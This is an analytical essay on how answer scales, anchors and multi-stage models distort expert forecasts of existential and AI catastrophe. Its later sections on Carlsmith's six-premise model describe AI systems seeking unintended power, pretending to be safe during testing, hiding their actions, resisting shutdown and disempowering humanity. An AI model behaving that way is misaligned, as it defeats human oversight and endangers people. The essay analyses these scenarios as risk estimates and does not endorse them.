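The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on these threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6 percent, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent.

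The institute also put the question to 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read ten examples of probabilities written as odds, then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The examples included a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

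| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This is by far the largest result in this section, but the comparison changed two things at once. The examples may have acted as anchors, since the answers were fairly close to the chance of becoming president. The answer format may also have mattered. In everyday life, people see percentages mostly for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election victory, and "1 in X" for rare ones, such as winning a lottery. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, someone would have to write 0.0000067 percent.

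Readers who discussed the result online disagreed about which change was responsible. One proposed testing this by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and giving other people examples of fairly likely events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. Very low answers from the first group would suggest that the rare examples were the cause, while very low answers from the second would suggest that it was the odds format.

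The low answers are not necessarily better. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which would imply about a 1-in-13,000 chance of natural extinction over 77 years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may be lower. But 1 in 15 million is about a thousand times lower than the mammal figure, even though it also includes the risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

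The experts and superforecasters did not take part in this comparison. In the online discussion, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably mattered less for tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller for superforecasters and still make a massive difference to their estimates.

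Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He has said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The institute listed better methods for eliciting such forecasts among five possible research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

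### Scales, sliders and pre-filled values

There is better evidence that the answer scale affects professionals. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), had clinicians judge how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone. When the scale offered more choices among small probabilities, the clinicians gave lower probabilities. Neither training in such judgments nor asking for frequencies, such as 10 out of 100, instead of probabilities removed the effect.

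People may take the range of a scale as a hint about which answers are normal, and they may want to avoid its extremes. On a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, a clinician who thinks the risk is 2 percent must choose between 0 and 10. A slider that moves in whole percentage points creates the same problem for someone who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent.

The slider's starting position could add a further error. Suppose an expert thinks the probability is 1 percent, but the starting position gets one tenth of the weight in the expert's answer. A slider that starts at 50 would produce an answer of 5.9 percent, and one that starts at 0 would produce 0.9 percent. A number already typed into an answer box could have the same influence, and a hurried expert might leave it there. The studies of AI risk described above did not test either feature, so these figures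 are only illustrative.

The limits of a scale can also make experts appear to agree more than they do. In the ransomware model, the nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

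The research group AI Impacts has compared question formats in several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

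An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In three rounds of the survey, it was decades later:

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
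| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart and colleagues reported the 2023 results from 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI has advanced so much since then that these dates are now of only historical interest as forecasts. The gap still matters because AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain it.

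Earlier questions may explain part of the gap. Before the question about every occupation, people estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about that job could have reminded them of obstacles they would have overlooked, or its date could have become an anchor. People who answered the question about tasks did not answer these questions first.

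AI Impacts also varied the question format. It asked some people for the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and others for the probability at fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The second group's answers implied later dates overall. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between asking for probabilities and asking for the values that correspond to given probabilities.

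Asking when the probability will reach 90 percent implies that it will, which may encourage earlier dates. A pull toward one half is a less convincing explanation, because it would raise the low probabilities that people give for the next decade or two and so make the dates earlier, not later. AI Impacts combined both formats in its overall estimates, so the year it reported for an even chance of every task, 2047, depends partly on how many people received each format.

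The 2023 survey contained a similar conflict about extinction. The median researcher gave a 5 percent probability to future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other researchers were asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10 percent. The second question covers only some of the ways the first outcome could happen, so its probability should not be higher. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as support theory predicts. Many people also answer in round numbers, and 5 and 10 percent are often adjacent choices, so a small difference in opinion could have doubled the median.

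## Multiplying stages and adding pathways: which way the error runs

Risk models multiply or add experts' probability estimates, so small errors in the estimates can become a large error in the result. Critics of multi-stage models argue that multiplying makes the final probability too low, but psychologists have found that people who judge a chain of events as a whole usually overestimate its probability. Both can be right, because the critics are describing separate judgments of each stage and the psychologists a single judgment of the whole chain.

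### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave each a probability of 50 percent. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2.

By the middle of March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Two more stages at 50 percent each would have left him a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities, and gets a figure that is much too small. He attributed the fallacy to three errors.

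One mistake is updating too little on the earlier stages. The probability of a late stage should assume that Trump had already passed all the earlier ones, and a candidate who has done that is probably stronger than he first looked. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015. Knowing the rule may not prevent the mistake, because imagining a surprising success tends to change people's minds less than seeing it happen.

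People also overlook alternative routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky thought this mattered little in Silver's case, but Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, doubted that failing any one stage would have ended the campaign. If a candidate who fails a stage still has a 40 percent chance of continuing, the probability of getting past each stage rises from 50 to 70 percent, and the probability of getting past all six rises from 1.6 to 12 percent.

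The remaining error is a preference for middling probabilities. The market price implied about 90 percent for Trump's fifth stage and 80 percent for the sixth. Yudkowsky pointed out that without a market behind them, such figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who had read about the dangers of overconfidence. But someone who never gives a stage more than 80 percent will give a ten-stage outcome at most 11 percent, and a twenty-stage outcome at most about 1 percent. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to list more stages.

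Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam tested Silver's reasoning by applying it to all 17 original candidates, each of whom had to attract attention, survive scrutiny, do well in early states, build an organisation, collect delegates and secure a majority. If every candidate had a 50 percent chance at each of these six stages, their probabilities of winning would add up to only 27 percent, although one of them was almost certain to win. Dividing the probability equally would have given each candidate 6 percent, and Trump was leading the polls. This shows that six even chances are a poor description of a typical candidate's prospects. It doesn't prove that Silver was inconsistent, since a forecaster can give one candidate 2 percent and another 40.

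Silver raised the estimate several times over the following months, reaching 12 to 13 percent in early January, according to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016). Looking back in May, he wrote that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, which "may have been most of the problem". *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) reports that he called 2 or 5 percent too low, and 10 or 15 percent entirely appropriate. Six equal stages would give 10 to 15 percent if each had a probability of 68 to 73 percent. Raising the probability of each stage from 50 to 70 percent, a difference few people would argue about for a single stage, increases the result over six stages by a factor of seven.

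Silver also noted that one event is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Trump's victory favours an estimate of 12 percent over one of 2 percent by a factor of six, which is evidence but not proof. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver nevertheless judged the early forecasts overconfident. The 2 percent estimate was a very confident forecast that Trump would lose, even though Silver reached it by giving him an even chance at each stage.

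### Stages that share a cause

Ignoring the connections between stages can make their combined probability far too low. Imagine 100 beans drawn from a jar that is equally likely to hold all red, all green or all blue jelly beans. Each bean has a 1/3 probability of being blue, and multiplying these 100 probabilities together gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The correct probability that all 100 are blue is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too.

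Election stages are not as closely connected as the beans, but they can share a cause in the same way. Suppose a candidate is either strong, with a 90 percent chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. Nobody knows which, and both are equally likely. Before the campaign, the probability of passing any given stage is 50 percent. Every success then makes it more likely that the candidate is strong:

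| Stage | Probability without considering earlier stages | Probability given that the candidate passed all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 1.6% | 27% |

After four successes, the probability of passing the last two stages is 81 percent. A forecaster who ignored the connection between the stages would still give 25 percent. This invented candidate's progress closely resembles Trump's, which is why Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam treat this dependence as the real problem with the forecast. A forecaster who updated only halfway, giving 70 percent for each stage after the first, would get 8 percent for the whole chain, which is closer than 1.6 percent but less than a third of the right answer.

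Success at one stage can also make success at the next less likely. A cyberattack that gets through one company's defences may prompt other companies to fix the same weakness. If two stages each have a 50 percent probability, but success at the first lowers the probability of the second to 20 percent, the correct product is 10 percent, while multiplying the two unconditional figures gives 25 percent. Ignoring dependence makes the product too low only when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

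For a list of pathways, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Someone who wrongly treats the 100 beans as independent will think it almost certain that at least one is blue, when the correct probability is again 1/3. Pathways to an AI catastrophe may share causes, such as careless developers or weak regulation. If they do, an analyst who treats the pathways as independent will get a total probability that is too high.

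### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the chances of avoiding them. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied to each criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

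He had in fact used conditional probabilities, and explained this in a footnote. The figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully take in what they would imply, and called this a real drawback of the method. But he had tried to do so when he gave a low probability to the risk that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that could scan brains would probably have very cheap computers.

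A reader of Yudkowsky's post explained why trying may not be enough. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3 percent chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival. Kaufman's model had around thirty probabilities, and he would have had to consider possibilities like this at every step.

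Kaufman thought the only serious route was for future scientists to scan the preserved brain and simulate it. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1 percent, because the chemicals used in preservation are so toxic. He thought the other routes people suggested were even less likely. If he was right, leaving all these routes out made little difference.

Kaufman conceded more about middling probabilities. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. This is another case of the inflated residual branch, here at several points in one model. He corrected it in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded that version as a trick of unpacking. Kaufman also denied that he had wanted a low answer. He had chosen a threshold before building the model and would have signed up for cryonics if the result had been above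 it.

The dispute is partly about the name "multiple-stage fallacy". The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't itself be a fallacy. A reader complained that the name lets critics dismiss any multi-stage estimate without showing which mistake it contains. The name matters less than the stage probabilities, and anyone who thinks their product is too low should be able to say which ones to raise.

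Kaufman argued that multiplying stages generally works well. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will go on to visit a website, create an account and buy something, and he reported that such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. Their success is weaker evidence for models of AI catastrophe, because businesses can measure each step on thousands of customers, while nobody can measure the steps to a catastrophe. Another participant in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, had multiplied stages all the time. Both sides relied on a handful of examples, and Kaufman asked for more. Experiments that compare direct and multiplied estimates on questions with known answers are a better test.

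### When answers drift toward the middle

The preference for middling probabilities can make the result too high or too low, depending on whether the parts are likely or unlikely and whether the model multiplies or adds them.

Suppose people halve the log-odds of every probability they judge. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and halving the logarithm of a number takes its square root, so:

Reported odds = √(true odds)

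For a question with two possible answers, the log-odds formula for equal shares with w at 0.5 takes the square root of the odds. A probability of 90 percent has odds of 9, so the person reports odds of 3, or 75 percent. A probability of 10 percent has odds of 1/9, which become 1/3, or 25 percent. A probability of 2 percent has odds of 1/49, which become 1/7, or 12.5 percent. A probability of 50 percent does not change.

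The table shows what happens in three models when a person distorts every answer in this way. For comparison, it includes the person's answer to a single direct question about the outcome, with the same distortion.

| Model | Correct probability | Answer to one direct question | Result from separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six stages, each 90% | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Three stages, each 10% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
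| Five independent pathways, each 2% | 10% | 25% | 49% |

With likely stages, the product is far too low, as Yudkowsky argued. With unlikely stages, it is too high, though closer to the truth than the direct answer. The sum of the unlikely pathways is five times the true value. A milder pull, with w at 0.3, makes each error smaller but doesn't change its direction. The results are then 31, 0.6 and 27 percent respectively.

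The results for stages arise because a pull toward one half lowers any factor above one half and raises any factor below it. When all the factors move in the same direction, so does their product. Pathways are easiest to analyze through the probability that none of them occurs. If five pathways each have a 2 percent probability, each has a 98 percent probability of not occurring, so the calculation is the same as for a chain of five likely stages. The person reports each 98 percent probability as 87.5 percent. The product falls from 90 to 51 percent, so the probability of at least one pathway rises from 10 to 49 percent.

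Many chains contain both likely and unlikely stages, and the unlikely ones have more influence on the error in the product. Halving the log-odds can lower a single factor by at most 17 percent of its value, but it raises a 1 percent stage to 9 percent. In a chain with five stages at 90 percent and one at 10 percent, the correct and distorted products are both 5.9 percent, because the overestimate of the one unlikely stage offsets the underestimates of the other five. The number of stages in a model is therefore not enough to tell whether the product will be too high or too low.

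Adding stages makes the problem worse if the outcome's true probability stays the same. Suppose an event with a probability of 50 percent is split into ten equal stages of 93 percent each. The distorted answers would multiply to 9 percent. With twenty equal stages they would multiply to 3 percent, and with still more the product would approach zero. Under this kind of distortion, Yudkowsky's claim that enough stages can make anything look improbable is correct.

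These results depend on strong assumptions. The person must start with accurate conditional probabilities and distort them all to the same degree. The pathways must be independent, and both lists must be complete. The pull must also be toward one half. An expert who sees a baseline of 10 percent next to every question may be pulled toward that figure instead, which would leave estimates for 10 percent stages unchanged and lower estimates for 90 percent stages more than a pull toward one half would.

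Halving the log-odds is close to what students did in an experiment by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. The 29 students, at the University of Basel, saw forty marbles from each of five boxes, then another forty later. After each round, they judged the probability of drawing a particular kind of marble. The samples matched the true proportions exactly.

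| True probability | Average estimate | Prediction if people halve the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (two boxes) | 83% and 82% | 81% |
| 80% | 71% | 67% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 33% |
| 5% (two boxes) | 24% and 27% | 19% |

Multiplying these averages reproduces both kinds of error. The chance of drawing the common kind of marble from both of the 95 percent boxes is 90 percent, but the average estimates multiply to 68 percent. For the rare kind, the chance is 0.25 percent, but the average estimates multiply to 6.5 percent, about 26 times too high. Random errors in recall could produce the same pattern, since they also push extreme estimates toward the middle, but the cause makes little difference to someone multiplying the estimates.

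The distortion was weaker when people had more information. In a second experiment, 41 students each saw 100 marbles from every box before each round of judgments. Those who could see their earlier estimates gave 83 percent for a true probability of 85 percent, and 28 percent for a true probability of 25 percent. Experts on AI catastrophe have no such samples, so their answers might be more like those in the first experiment, but nobody has tested this.

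Less extreme probabilities are sometimes more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described a test with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values so low or so high that they saw only a 10 percent chance of the true figure lying beyond them, which is odds of 9 to 1. A second group judged the odds for the same values, and their median answer was 3 to 1. Events that the first group had put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time, while events that the second group put at 34 percent on average happened 26 percent of the time. The second group's answers were closer to the actual frequencies because the first group had been too confident.

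### How people judge chains and lists as a whole

People make a different error when they judge a chain all at once. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, people chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although the probability of winning it is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48 percent.

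Bar-Hillel also offered a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red. The probability of winning is 52 percent, but most people preferred the single draw at 50 percent. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) concludes that people judge the probability of a compound event as too close to that of its components. They therefore overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will.

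Tversky and Kahneman explained this as anchoring. People start from the probability of one component, which the question gives them, and don't adjust it enough. They expected this to make planners too optimistic about projects such as a product launch, which succeeds only if every step succeeds. They also expected people to underestimate the risk of an accident at a nuclear reactor, which fails if any essential part fails. An AI catastrophe could resemble either case, depending on whether it takes a long series of failures or only one of many possible failures.

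The bets don't show how large the errors are, because a mistake of only two percentage points is enough to make someone prefer a 48 percent chance to a 50 percent chance. Nilsson and colleagues measured the errors directly by asking the Basel students for the probability of drawing particular marbles from two boxes. The students' answers were too high by 17 to 18 percentage points on average. Seeing more marbles helped them rank the pairs more accurately but did not reduce this excess.

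Nilsson and colleagues think that many people average the components instead of multiplying them, giving more weight to the lower one:

Judged P(A and B) = 0.8 × lower probability + 0.2 × higher probability

For components of 50 and 80 percent, this gives 56 percent, but the correct product for independent events is 40 percent. In the first round, averaging fit the answers of 14 of the 19 most consistent students better than multiplying did. In the second round, it fit 13 of 21 better, which could be chance. People who average can get the order of the pairs roughly right and still overestimate most of the probabilities, as the students did.

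An average can never be lower than its lowest component, so adding stages to a chain need not lower the judgment. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found the corresponding mistake for lists. People very often judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, which is impossible. The participants had not misread "or" as excluding the case where both happen, and the pattern of their mistakes again fitted averaging.

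The overestimation of chains is not limited to drawing marbles, a task far removed from judging world events. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them, and asked for answers both as percentages and as chances. People used different strategies in different situations, and all of them led to overestimation.

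### Detail that makes a story more convincing

People can even judge a chain more probable than one of its own stages, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students whether Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

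Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake in forecasts. In 1982 they asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Others judged the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. They also questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Different people judged the two versions of each event:

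| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a story | Average for the outcome alone | Average with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A deadly flood in North America | A California earthquake that causes a deadly flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% |
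| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Adding the invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the estimate, even though relations could also have broken down for many other reasons. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people first judge how likely the outcome would be if its cause occurred, and that this high conditional probability then anchors their estimate of the chance that both will happen. The effect was smaller for oil, perhaps because a large fall in consumption already brings a rise in prices to mind.

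An extra condition has to fit the outcome as a cause to raise people's probability judgments. Of 115 students, 58 percent thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. In another group, 29 percent made this mistake when the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age. In the research on unpacking, far-fetched examples also failed to raise judgments.

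A chain of stages can also be read as a story. Suppose an analyst writes that a company rushes out a powerful AI model, a criminal group steals it, and the group uses it to shut down a power grid. Someone who judges the whole sequence at once may find it more believable than the bare statement that AI will help to shut down a power grid, and give it a higher probability, but may well give it a lower one after judging the three stages separately and multiplying. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but warned that using them as the main way to judge probabilities can be "highly misleading".

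### Where multiplying corrects the judgment

If people know the component probabilities, multiplying them removes the error. Anyone who works out 0.9 to the seventh power will stop preferring the seven draws in Bar-Hillel's bet. The conjunction fallacy also becomes impossible, since multiplying by a probability can't make a number larger.

Some of the benefit comes just from looking at the components. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group a higher figure. Only 31 percent did so when they first estimated the percentage of men over 55. Asking about 100 men instead of percentages lowered the rate to 25 percent, and combining the two changes lowered it to 11 percent. In Nilsson and colleagues' second experiment, students who could see their own estimates for the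 separate boxes overestimated the pairs by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 points for students who had to remember their estimates.

If people must also judge the components, multiplying replaces one error with another. In Bar-Hillel's example, a person who judged the chance of each draw to be 89 percent instead of 90 would get 44 percent for all seven. That is four points too low, a larger error than the two-point mistake that the bets demonstrate.

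The table compares the two errors in the three models from earlier. In the first type of whole judgment, the person averages accurate component probabilities. In the second, the person averages component probabilities already pulled toward one half. Both are simplifications, since the experiments on averaging used only two events at a time.

| Model | Correct probability | Average of accurate components | Average of distorted components | Distorted components combined correctly |
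|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six stages, each 90% | 53% | 90% | 75% | 18% |
| Three stages, each 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Five independent pathways, each 2% | 10% | 2% | 12.5% | 49% |

Multiplying is clearly better for a chain of unlikely stages. The product is 16 times too high, but the averages are 100 and 250 times too high. The choice is much closer for the six likely stages, where the product is 35 points too low and the averages are 37 and 22 points too high. The better method there depends on whether people distort the stages only when asked about them one at a time. With a milder pull (w = 0.3), multiplying would be more accurate than either average, because the product would be 22 points too low and the averages 37 and 29 points too high.

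This research therefore gives some support to both critics and defenders of multi-stage models. Critics can point out that a careful expert may report 75 percent for a stage that should get 90, and defenders can reply that the same expert would probably have overestimated the probability of the whole chain without dividing it into stages. Nate Soares later made the critics' argument against Carlsmith's six-premise model of AI catastrophe.

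### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Adding pathways can lead to the same mistake in the opposite direction, which some people call the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many ways an outcome could happen, gives each a small but exaggerated probability, and adds them up to a total that is much too high. Each probability looks reasonable on its own, as does the probability of each stage in a long chain.

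Under the square-root distortion, the reverse fallacy is an exact mirror image of the error from multiplying stages. If an outcome has a probability of 50 percent, the estimate falls to 9 percent when an analyst splits it into ten equal stages. It rises to 91 percent with ten equal, independent pathways and to 97 percent with twenty. The proportional error is larger for rare events. Twenty independent pathways at 0.1 percent each have a combined probability of 2 percent, but the distortion raises each one to 3.1 percent, which gives a combined estimate of 46 percent.

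Yudkowsky warned that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Someone who wants to raise the alarm about AI has a similar reason to list more pathways. The calculation is often only implied. A person may say that catastrophe is "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the audience thinking it must be likely. But a long list supports a high probability only if the pathways are likely enough, and overlap little enough, for their combined probability to be high.

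Listing pathways can still correct an error, because people who judge a list as a whole tend to underestimate its combined probability. If an expert gives five pathways at 2 percent each a combined probability of 2 percent, adding up accurate estimates would bring the answer to the correct 10 percent. But a slight pull toward the middle distorts small probabilities the most, and an expert's estimate can easily go from 2 percent to 49 percent.

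Breaking each unlikely pathway into stages can remove part of that error. Suppose each of the five pathways requires a 10 percent event followed by a 20 percent event, so its probability is 2 percent. A person who halves the log-odds would report 25 and 33 percent for the two stages, which multiply to 8.3 percent. The same person would give 12.5 percent for the pathway as a whole. Using stages therefore lowers the total for all five pathways from 49 to 35 percent, still well above the correct 10 percent.

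## The dispute over multi-stage estimates of AI catastrophe

Much of the argument about multiplying the probabilities of stages in AI risk concerns one model. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Critics replied that the six-premise form had made the answer too low. Others object that long lists of things humanity must get right can make the risk look too high, with catastrophe almost certain.

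### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The model covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have because their objectives are flawed. He calls such systems misaligned.

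| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** people can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
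| **Damage:** some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| **Disempowerment:** the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The feasibility figure came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy. He left a 20 percent chance that the incentives premise was false, because collections of specialised systems, none of which plans ahead or models the effects of gaining power, might do most of the work people want done.

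He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, which is all developers need. Testing should also expose many bad systems before release, unless they successfully pretend to be safe.

The premise that AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage got 65 percent because, if alignment is that hard and the incentives are strong, some careless developers will probably release dangerous systems. Disempowerment got a lower probability because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might still bring the systems under control after such a loss.

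Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. When he entered low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10 percent but gave no new figures for the premises.

### His warnings and rewritten versions

Carlsmith, who had read Yudkowsky on the multiple-stage fallacy, warned readers that his own model was open to all three of the errors Yudkowsky described. But he also warned that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Finding a bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

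He described the product as a lower bound, because misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, a developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He kept feasibility at 65 percent, and assigned 35 percent to alignment difficulty and 20 percent to a final premise that misaligned systems would disempower humanity catastrophically. The product is 4.6 percent.

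Carlsmith lowered the probability of alignment difficulty from 40 to 35 percent in the short version because it does not assume strong incentives. But dropping that requirement means the event includes more cases, so its overall probability should be at least the long version's 5.1 percent. To reach that figure, the final premise would need a probability of about 23 percent instead of 20. Carlsmith regarded differences of this size as noise and rounded both products to 5 percent, but the example shows how easily an author can assign inconsistent probabilities to two versions of one argument, even when trying to keep them consistent.

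He also turned the premises around, so that readers would judge whether things would go well. In the short version, there is a 35 percent chance that the systems never become feasible. If they do, there is a 65 percent chance that alignment is not much harder. If it is, there is still an 80 percent chance of avoiding disempowerment. The probability that humanity escapes at one of these points is:

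0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.95

These are the old figures subtracted from 1. A reader who answers both versions from scratch may find that the wording affects their estimates, but Carlsmith's own answers could show little about this because he had deliberately made them agree. He said the exercise probably did little to remove bias.

### What has happened to the first two premises

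AI progress has made Carlsmith's 65 percent estimate for feasibility look much too low. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) points to a year of rapid improvement in AI agents and of AI breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He cut his probability that artificial general intelligence "isn't coming soon" from 15 to 5 percent, and thinks such intelligence will most likely exist by 2040. This is close to what Carlsmith's premise describes, but not quite the same.

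The premise also requires planning and an understanding of power, and AI was further from meeting these requirements. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. But Carlsmith's deadline is still more than forty years away.

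The 80 percent estimate for the incentives premise also looks too low now that companies are openly building AI agents. One critic misread it as the chance that anybody would even try to build agentic AI. The premise concerns only systems that meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, and some other design might be more useful by the time such systems are possible. But even the researcher who corrected the critic gave the premise a probability of 90 to 95 percent.

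Even if both premises were now certain, the product would stay below 10 percent, because the other four figures multiply to 9.9 percent. To reach his revised total, Carlsmith would therefore have to raise the figure for a later premise or allow more for catastrophes outside the model. Earlier arrival could also change the figures for the later premises, because it leaves less time to solve alignment and more time before 2070 for something to go wrong.

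### One in 2ⁿ

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the report's structure had largely produced its answer. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will give each a probability of around one half, so the product will be around 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 percent for six stages and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4 percent.

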